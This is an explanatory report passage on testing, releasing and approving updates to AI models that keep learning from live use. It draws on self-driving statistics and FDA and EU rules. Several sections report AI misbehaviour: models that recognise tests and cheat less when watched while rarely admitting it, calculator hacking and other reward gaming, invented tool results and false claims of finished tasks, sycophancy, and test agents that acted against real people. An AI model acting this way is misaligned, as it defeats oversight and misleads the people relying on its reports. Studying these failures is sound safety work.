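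The failure rate is meant to be higher on test prompts than in live use, because the prompts exist to provoke failures. The gap would matter less if the two rates rose and fell together, but often they didn't. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the live rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the live rate for a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test results predicted the direction of change in only seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no version failed on any of the test prompts.

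### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

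Models don't always reveal that they have recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a developer who searches transcripts for such remarks would miss most cases. The Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

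Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one sentence and one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

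OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found, by contrast, that tests made six models look worse than they were. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

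The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments used different models and the sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together, the findings suggest that a developer can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than the test results.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Even a realistic test that the model doesn't recognise may be too small to reveal rare failures. Suppose a model fails each case independently with probability p. The probability that it passes n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If the model passes all n cases, the developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

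If a system answers 1,000 test questions without a failure, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 questions without a failure. If one answer fails, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of questions, and the developer needs about 950,000 questions in total, with no second failure, to rule out the same rates.

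Even rarer failures will probably not appear in testing at all. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a million trials have a roughly 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including a failure. The developer would need 30 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet a product with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures in that day.

In practice, the bound is often weaker than 3/n. The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the cases resemble live use, and the grader notices every failure. A million variations on a hundred prompts are far from a million independent trials. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

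Red-teamers can do much better than these figures suggest because they don't sample at random. An expert who knows where to look may need only an afternoon to find a failure that would rarely occur in ordinary conversations. Finding it proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how much testing it can take to demonstrate safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table shows the distances needed for 95% confidence.

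| What the developer wants to show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show, before release, that the cars were safe.

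The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) had driven more than 270 million miles without human drivers by the end of June 2026. It estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. In its Waymo Safety Impact data, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Even a record of no deaths would barely meet the easiest standard in the table. Waymo needed live use to collect this much evidence.

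### Which evidence survives an update

RAND's calculation applies to a system that stays the same, but developers usually update self-driving cars while they are collecting the miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. For parts that use machine learning, it says data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work.

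Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much evidence about an old version of a system could count towards a new one under stated assumptions. In their example, a developer is 90% confident, before any road tests, that version A of a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Given that confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as human drivers. If the developer then replaces A with version B, the number of further miles needed to reach the same conclusion about B depends on how confident the developer is that B is no worse than A.

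| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure means that B needs more miles than A did, even though the developer has A's clean record and is 80% confident that B is at least as safe. This is because the method uses the worst case consistent with the developer's stated beliefs. In that case, there is a 20% chance that A was almost perfect and B is just below the required standard. A's record can't rule this out, however long it is. A very long record can even increase the number of miles B needs, because it makes it more plausible that A was exceptionally safe. The developer also had separate reasons to expect A to be very safe, but its only reason to trust B is the comparison with A.

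Old evidence can lose value even when the software doesn't change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. In the paper's example, if there is 90% confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. The method gives partial credit for old evidence, but it does not yet cover software updates.

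It would be hard to justify 99% confidence that a language model has not become worse at anything after training on live use. The experiments on forgetting showed that training can damage skills the new data never exercised. Some of the earlier testing remains useful, though.

| Evidence | Its value after the weights change |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and graders | Reusable, provided the model hasn't trained on the tasks |
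| Tests of separate software, such as a block on deleting files | Still valid if that software and its role haven't changed |
| Scores and failure rates | Describe the old version; the developer must measure them again |
| Attacks found by experts | Testers can repeat them at once, but must also search for new ones |
| Records of live conversations | Show what users ask for, but not how the new model will respond |

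The time between updates limits how much testing a developer can repeat. To get 600,000 clean trials of Composer within each five-hour cycle, Cursor would have to run about 33 every second, and each could be a long programming task.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Records of live conversations become more useful if a developer can see how a new model would have responded in them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method for this called Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

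1. Software selects user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model measures how often each known kind occurs, and OpenAI uses that rate as its forecast for live use.
5. After release, the same grading model measures the real rate, so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

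Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

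The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Live rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
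| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but calculator hacking tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

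To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to messages from its own live conversations. The resulting rates differed from the live rates, which a perfect simulation would have reproduced, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected.

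The simulation's forecasts were better than those from Challenging Prompts. When the live rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. But overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption was more accurate for nine of the 20 behaviours. The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about these larger changes, but before release it doesn't know which behaviours will change that much.

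OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before seeing the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results, they replaced that set with forecasts from an improved simulation. After looking at the results, they corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. With these corrections, the simulation still did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer treat this as confirming their hypothesis.

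The evidence on test recognition is clearer. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. It also mentioned being in an alignment test in very few conversations of either kind.

According to an analysis done afterwards, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common. The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found nothing new. The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, the result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. For a behaviour it already tracks, OpenAI puts the limit of measurement at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

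Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A file or website may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model could cause real damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, past tool calls and read-only access to some online services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the added material, the figure was 11.6%.

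Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat collection. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to detect behaviours such as deception. Without it, the average error for these behaviours was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though this difference could be due to chance. Public data allows a rough independent check, but with errors this large, the check could easily miss a doubling in misbehaviour.

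The method has other limits. It simulates only one response, so it can miss problems that develop over a long conversation. People may use a more capable model for tasks that don't appear in the old records. The developer also needs many records. If the developer of the hospital tool that reads 40 scans a day replayed a year's scans and found no failures, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 4,900.

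### How testing and live learning compare

The table compares testing before release, including Deployment Simulation, with learning from live use.

| | Testing before release | Learning from live use |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Limited, though replayed conversations help | High, with real users, tasks and tools |
| Rare, severe harms | Experts can search for them deliberately | The harm usually comes before the lesson |
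| Who bears the harm | Usually nobody outside the test | Users and sometimes other people |
| Speed of repair | Before anyone is affected, but it may delay the release | From a few hours to several months |
| Examination by outsiders | Practical, because the version is fixed | Difficult if the version changes every few hours |

Live learning is weakest on rare, severe harms. A catastrophic failure gives the developer one training example, which has little effect in a large batch. Users may not even report the failure, as with the booking confirmations that customers couldn't tell were false.

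Testing can hurt outsiders too, and making a test more realistic can increase that risk. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents being tested for hacking ability took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, but this also let them reach real targets. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. By 1 October, it had resumed most of its testing.

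Live learning can repair common faults quickly, but developers can sometimes do so without it. OpenAI, for example, rolled back GPT-4o, which involved no training on users' complaints. Training is more useful for faults that are widespread but hard to describe in an instruction, such as suggesting code at the wrong moment.

Frequent updates make it difficult for outsiders to examine a model. A company that releases a new version every five hours will release about 33 in a week. If the institute's experts need several hours to find a universal jailbreak, users may already have a different version by the time they find one. Outsiders could still test a saved checkpoint, but their results would apply to an old version unless the company kept it in service.

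### The argument over gradual release

RAND's figures can also be used to argue for releasing some systems before anyone has proved them safe. If the proof would take centuries of test driving, insisting on it means never releasing the cars. Kalra and Paddock note that delay also does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers, who go on causing crashes in the meantime. Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013. The researchers suggest pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that change as evidence accumulates.

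A developer can use the evidence so far to decide how widely to release a system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to do this for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer calculates a conservative probability that the cars will drive without failure over some future period, and uses it to set the number of cars to deploy. If those cars drive safely, the prediction becomes stronger and the developer can deploy more.

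Without other evidence, gradual release would be slow under the 3/n rule. After 600,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 200,000. At that rate, the next 20,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure, and the next 600,000 would include three on average. A developer who wanted to keep the chance of failure at each stage below 10% could add only about 3% to the total number of conversations each time. Strong evidence from testing and design would justify larger steps, so gradual release works best as an addition to testing.

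Supporters of learning from use would also train the model on what each stage reveals. Live use exposes the model to requests that testers didn't anticipate, and the model can't perform well there merely by recognising a test. Cursor's A/B test of Composer suggests that such training can make a product somewhat better for its users.

One objection is that a small release can give false reassurance, as the A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did. Different measurements would probably have revealed the sycophancy, so a small release is only as informative as the measurements that go with it. A small release also doesn't help with harms that users can't see or that take months to appear.

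Releasing a model to 1% of users first prevents most of the ordinary failures a bad version would cause, but it offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic. The first users may also include no criminals, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence that later users won't misuse the model. Random testing would miss these failures too, so the developer has to rely on deliberate attacks by experts and on limits to what the model can do. If the model fails the experts' tests, the developer should hold it back, however well it does with its first users.

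Critics also object that gradual release exposes people to risks they haven't accepted. Someone who joins a chatbot trial can leave it, but pedestrians have no say in whether self-driving cars use their streets. Kalra and Paddock propose that developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability in pilot studies. This could help compensate people who are hurt, but it wouldn't give pedestrians a choice about the risk.

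The pace of development also weakens the case for gradual release, which depends on having time to learn from each stage. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). If a company replaces a model before understanding the results, it starts the next release with less evidence than the argument assumes.

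Learning from use can cause the same difficulty within a single product, because gradual release builds up evidence about one version while each round of training replaces that version. A very large product may be able to retrain often and still gather enough evidence about each version. Cursor's Tab model receives at least 25 million requests between updates, enough to measure even quite rare failures if the software can recognise them. Most products have far less traffic. Their developers could keep the weights fixed while a release expands to more users, and use the records only to train the next version. Users would wait longer for improvements, but the evidence from each stage would still apply to the model they were using.

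## How each update is checked, released and approved

A developer that trains a model on live use has to decide whether each new checkpoint should replace the version people are using. Most developers run a series of checks, each closer to real use than the last. For medical devices and some other products, the law also limits which changes a developer may release without a new review.

### From regression tests to rollback

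The least demanding check is regression testing, in which the developer runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks the old version could do and looks for failures. Cursor runs tests like these in every five-hour cycle. They can reveal lost abilities if the developer looks at results on individual tasks as well as the average. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which updates made a system fail between 2.5% and 43% of the test items it had already solved, while its average score kept rising.

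Regression tests miss faults their tasks don't cover, and become less reliable with repeated use. A developer that tries many versions and keeps the highest scorer will sometimes choose one that was just lucky on those tasks. Hamm and Zhang measured this effect in a system that improves by rewriting its own instructions, without changing its weights. With ten test items for each type of task, the reused test overstated the improvement by 4.6 percentage points, even though the model that wrote the revisions never saw the items. When the model did see them, the overstatement was 6.8 points. With forty items per type, the overstatement was too small to distinguish from zero.

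The developer can then run the new version alongside the old one, a practice engineers call shadow running. Both versions answer the same live requests, but users get only the old version's answers. This catches crashes, slow responses and odd answers in the new version before they reach users. At the hospital that reads 40 brain scans a day, both versions of the tool could read every scan and a doctor could examine those on which they disagreed, though she would still miss any bleed that both versions had overlooked.

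Shadow running can't show how people would react to the new version's answers, because they never see them. Like Deployment Simulation, shadow running needs simulated tools for agents, and it works poorly for long conversations, because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer.

An A/B test shows how people react to an update. Because each user gets one of the versions at random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model and not from the users. But the test covers only what the developer measures during the days or weeks it lasts, so a flawed model can do well, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did.

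If the A/B test goes well, the developer can release the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits how many people a common fault can affect and can reveal problems of scale, such as overloaded servers. Rare faults may not appear until later stages, when the new version handles more requests. Stages also take time, so a developer that updates every five hours would have only 100 minutes per stage, on average, to finish three stages before the next update.

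During each stage, monitoring software tracks measures such as errors, complaints and waiting times. A stopping rule, written in advance, sets the result at which engineers must halt the release. Without one, people who want the release to succeed may find reasons to wait for more data. The rule can't catch harms that the software doesn't measure, and checking the data repeatedly can stop good releases by mistake. If engineers test for a difference at the 5% level and look at the accumulating data ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A group sequential test corrects for this by using a stricter threshold at each look. With ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall chance at 5%.

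If monitoring reveals a serious fault, rolling back to an earlier version is usually much faster than training a correction, but the developer must have kept the old weights and software that can run them. A rollback doesn't remove bad code that the faulty version added to customers' projects or bad notes it saved in a chatbot's memory. In a product that learns from live use, the next training batch may also contain users' reactions to the faulty version. The developer can remove those reactions only if it has recorded which version produced each output.

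### Accepting an update only with enough evidence

All of these checks involve some luck, so a version with a slightly better score may really be worse. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed a method, called high-confidence policy improvement, that allows for this. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies it to self-driving cars and gives the rule as a formula. In words, the system adopts the candidate if

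lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance > current version's performance,

and otherwise keeps the current version. The lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate. At 95% confidence, the developer calculates it in such a way that the true performance will be above it in 95% of such tests.

Suppose programmers accept 30% of the current model's suggestions, and they accept 30.8% of 10,000 suggestions from a candidate. The usual approximation gives a lower bound of

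0.308 − 1.645 × √(0.308 × 0.692 / 10,000) ≈ 0.3004.

This is just above 30%, so the developer can release the candidate. With only 5,000 suggestions and the same acceptance rate, the bound would be about 29.7%, and the developer would keep the current model.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) notes that Thomas and colleagues offered three ways to calculate the bound. The calculation above resembles their second, which uses a t-test and assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Another, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records and measures how much the average varies. The safest uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of scores, but it needs more data. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simple one of this type, the candidate would need about 23,400 suggestions to pass at the same acceptance rate, compared with about 9,000 under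 the bell-curve approximation.

The method can also estimate a candidate's performance before any user sees it, by reweighting the old version's records the same way stale training data is reweighted. If the two versions differ greatly, the estimate is less certain, so its lower bound falls and the developer keeps the old version. Developers can therefore justify small changes from records alone more easily than large ones.

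The confidence applies only to the chosen measure, such as acceptance, not to whether the code is correct. Requiring proof of improvement also blocks harmless updates. A candidate exactly as good as the current version would pass only one time in twenty, though the developer might want it because it is cheaper to run. The developer can instead accept a candidate if the evidence shows that it is worse by no more than a small margin. The smaller the margin, the more data this takes. With an acceptance rate of about 30% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, a developer would need about 2.6 million suggestions from each version to give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. Cursor's Tab model gets ten times as many requests between updates, but the hospital's scan tool would need 33 years of scans to apply the same margin to its 2% error rate.

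### How small losses add up

If each update is allowed to lower the acceptance rate by up to 0.1 percentage points, small losses can add up. At one update every five hours, a system receives 144 updates in 30 days. Its acceptance rate could fall by 14.4 points in that time, for example from 30% to 15.6%, without any update breaking the rule.

A fall this large would require every update to lower the rate by the full tolerance. If each update instead moved the rate up or down by 0.1 points at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change would be about 1.2 points (0.1 × √144). The danger is training that pushes in the same direction every time, as Composer's reward did when it encouraged the model to ask questions instead of editing code.

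If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, treatment can get steadily worse while every drug passes its trial. Researchers who test drugs call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process in software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. The simulation measured the software's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved.

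In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. Under a policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values.

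Comparing every update with the original version limits these losses. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer could defend this policy as reasonable, since the law requires only that a device improve on care without it. But in another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement, and the policy performed about as badly as approving every update. After the early gains, a model much worse than the latest version could still beat the original. Comparing updates with the latest version gave the best average accuracy.

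Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Their policy also limits how many bad updates the tests can approve by mistake. If 144 candidates were each just bad enough to deserve rejection, tests with a 5% error rate would approve about seven of them. In the simulations, the policy therefore kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of fifteen rounds. Split equally across those rounds, that limit would give each test an error rate of about 1.3%. A looser policy permits more bad approvals when the software has also made proven improvements. Both policies controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved.

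*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these policies offer protection only if patients and data stay much the same. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients, its earlier comparisons may no longer apply.

### Choosing what to compare with

A rising average can hide a gradual decline on particular tasks. Suppose each update to a coding model raises its success rate on Python by 0.2 points and lowers it on database queries by 0.1. If the two tasks count equally, the average rises with every update, yet after 144 updates the model is 14.4 points worse at database queries. Hamm and Zhang prove that checking each task against the current version can't prevent this, because each drop is within the tolerance the check allows.

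They also prove that a fixed comparison does prevent it. Let η be the permitted loss and ε the largest measurement error. If every update must be within η of the original version on each task, no task can ever fall below its original score by more than

η + 2ε,

however many updates the developer accepts. With a tolerance of five points and a measurement error of one point, the limit is seven points. Comparing with the best score so far on each task gives the same limit below that best score, so it also protects later gains. Both rules require the average to improve on the current version's, unlike the original-only policy that did badly in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

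Hamm and Zhang tested these rules in simulated systems with six types of task and 300 decisions per run. They counted a run as a failure if the score on any type of task ever fell more than 20 points below its starting value. The table shows results for the hardest setting, where improving at one type of task often made the system worse at another. It also shows the average improvement in a smaller experiment, in which a language model with 4 billion weights repeatedly rewrote its own prompt.

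| What each update must pass | Simulated runs that failed | Improvement in the prompt experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A higher average score only | 40–98% | 44 points |
| Also a comparison with the current version on every task type | 20–58% | 34 points |
| Also a comparison with the original version | Under 1% | 37 points |
| Also a comparison with the best score so far | Under 1% | 34 points |

The fixed comparisons protected performance on every type of task but allowed less improvement. In the prompt experiment, checking updates against the current version worked just as well, probably because each run accepted only about four updates, so losses had little time to add up. The evidence for accumulated drift therefore comes from the proof and the simulations.

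The prompt experiment showed that a final test can easily miss harm. Under two rules that checked only the average score, 13 of 30 runs at some point used a prompt that had lost more than 20 points on one type of task. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. By the end, all of these losses had shrunk below 20 points. A developer that releases every accepted version has to check each one, because people may have used the bad ones.

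Full statistical guarantees require a lot of test data. In simulations that met all the conditions of the proofs, none of the 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average. But with 100 test items per type of task, the rules were so strict that they accepted only one update in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 fresh items per type for each decision, the rule that compares updates with the original version achieved 77% to 86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement, depending on how strongly the tasks conflicted.

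A developer can reduce the number of test items it needs by reusing them, provided that the training process receives only a pass or fail result for each update. If it also receives the scores, it can start to fit the test. Hamm and Zhang prove that, with only pass or fail results, the number of items needed depends mainly on how many updates the developer accepts, and that rejected updates add little. None of these rules protects an ability that the developer doesn't test.

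### The FDA's plan for future changes

A medical software company can't release a new version just because it has passed the company's own tests. When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, and later updates needed separate reviews. The agency has since introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes updates before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance issued in August 2025, recommends that the plan have three parts, which the table applies to the hospital's scan tool.

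| Part of the plan | What it contains | An example for the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model twice a year to miss fewer bleeds |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and release each change | Release a version only if it misses fewer bleeds on hidden scans from several hospitals, with no more false alarms |
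| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce those risks | Check whether the model gets worse for children or for any make of scanner |

The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Once the agency authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again. All three main review routes allow this, including the one for the riskiest devices.

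The company must follow the plan exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change usually needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device. A plan can cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. It can allow a tool for examining skin to work with more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but it can't allow a tool for doctors to become one for patients.

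Updates under a plan can be manual or automatic. They can also be global, so that every customer gets the same version, or local, so that the software adapts to one hospital or patient. The company has to specify which types it will use and how often updates may occur. When updates are automatic, the protocol's pass marks and rollback criteria have to settle much of what a human reviewer would otherwise decide. Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to consult the FDA early about automatic or local changes.

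The protocol includes many of the checks described above. It covers how training and test data are chosen, which parts of the model may change, the statistical tests, and the monitoring and rollback after release. It must also include a check that abilities the update wasn't meant to change don't get worse. The test data should come from several sites, so a developer whose only customer is a small hospital would struggle to produce a convincing protocol.

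The guidance contains a partial safeguard against drift. Many new devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. According to Brown and Szewczyk, if the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must match the version from before those changes. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version itself. The impact assessment must also consider the planned changes together. But the total loss a plan permits still depends on its pass marks and on which version the company applies them to.

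The guidance isn't binding, and companies can still submit each change separately. The FDA's page on it doesn't give the number of authorised devices that have a plan, so it doesn't show how often companies use the plans they are allowed to submit.

### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes that a company plans in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. A code editor's suggestions would not normally count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the requirements.

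Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The provider of the scan tool could therefore retrain it repeatedly within those limits without a new assessment.

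For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without outside review. It therefore also decides which future changes to include. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA reviews the plan for changes to a medical device before the company can follow it.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain. The imaginary lender created such a loop by retraining only on the applicants it had approved. A lender could respond with random checks or a holdout group, but the article doesn't prescribe a method. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against deliberate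 manipulation of the training data.

Neither paragraph has much practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, including Article 15. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, which is in a different section, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

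Systems already on sale by those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A provider could argue that retraining changes a model's weights but not its design. If regulators agreed, an older system could keep learning for years without meeting the new requirements. Otherwise, the provider would have a reason to stop retraining the model.

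### What counts as a substantial modification

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, shows how much this definition leaves open. In one of its examples, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. Using the same system to choose employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis, would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer retrains the model each year on the latest applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

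Whether an update needs a new assessment depends partly on how the provider described future changes in the first one. If the description is broad, the provider can make more changes without reassessment. A narrower description would give outsiders a clearer idea of what they had approved, but more updates would need reassessment.

In another example, a hospital uses four connected systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the alarm system now gets inputs unlike those it was tested on and may work less well, although nobody has changed it.

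The Act is also unclear about A/B tests. It exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a provider tries an update on some users of a high-risk system, regulators could treat this as research or as the release of a modified system. The Act does allow supervised real-world tests of high-risk systems, under conditions such as a registered plan and participants' informed consent.

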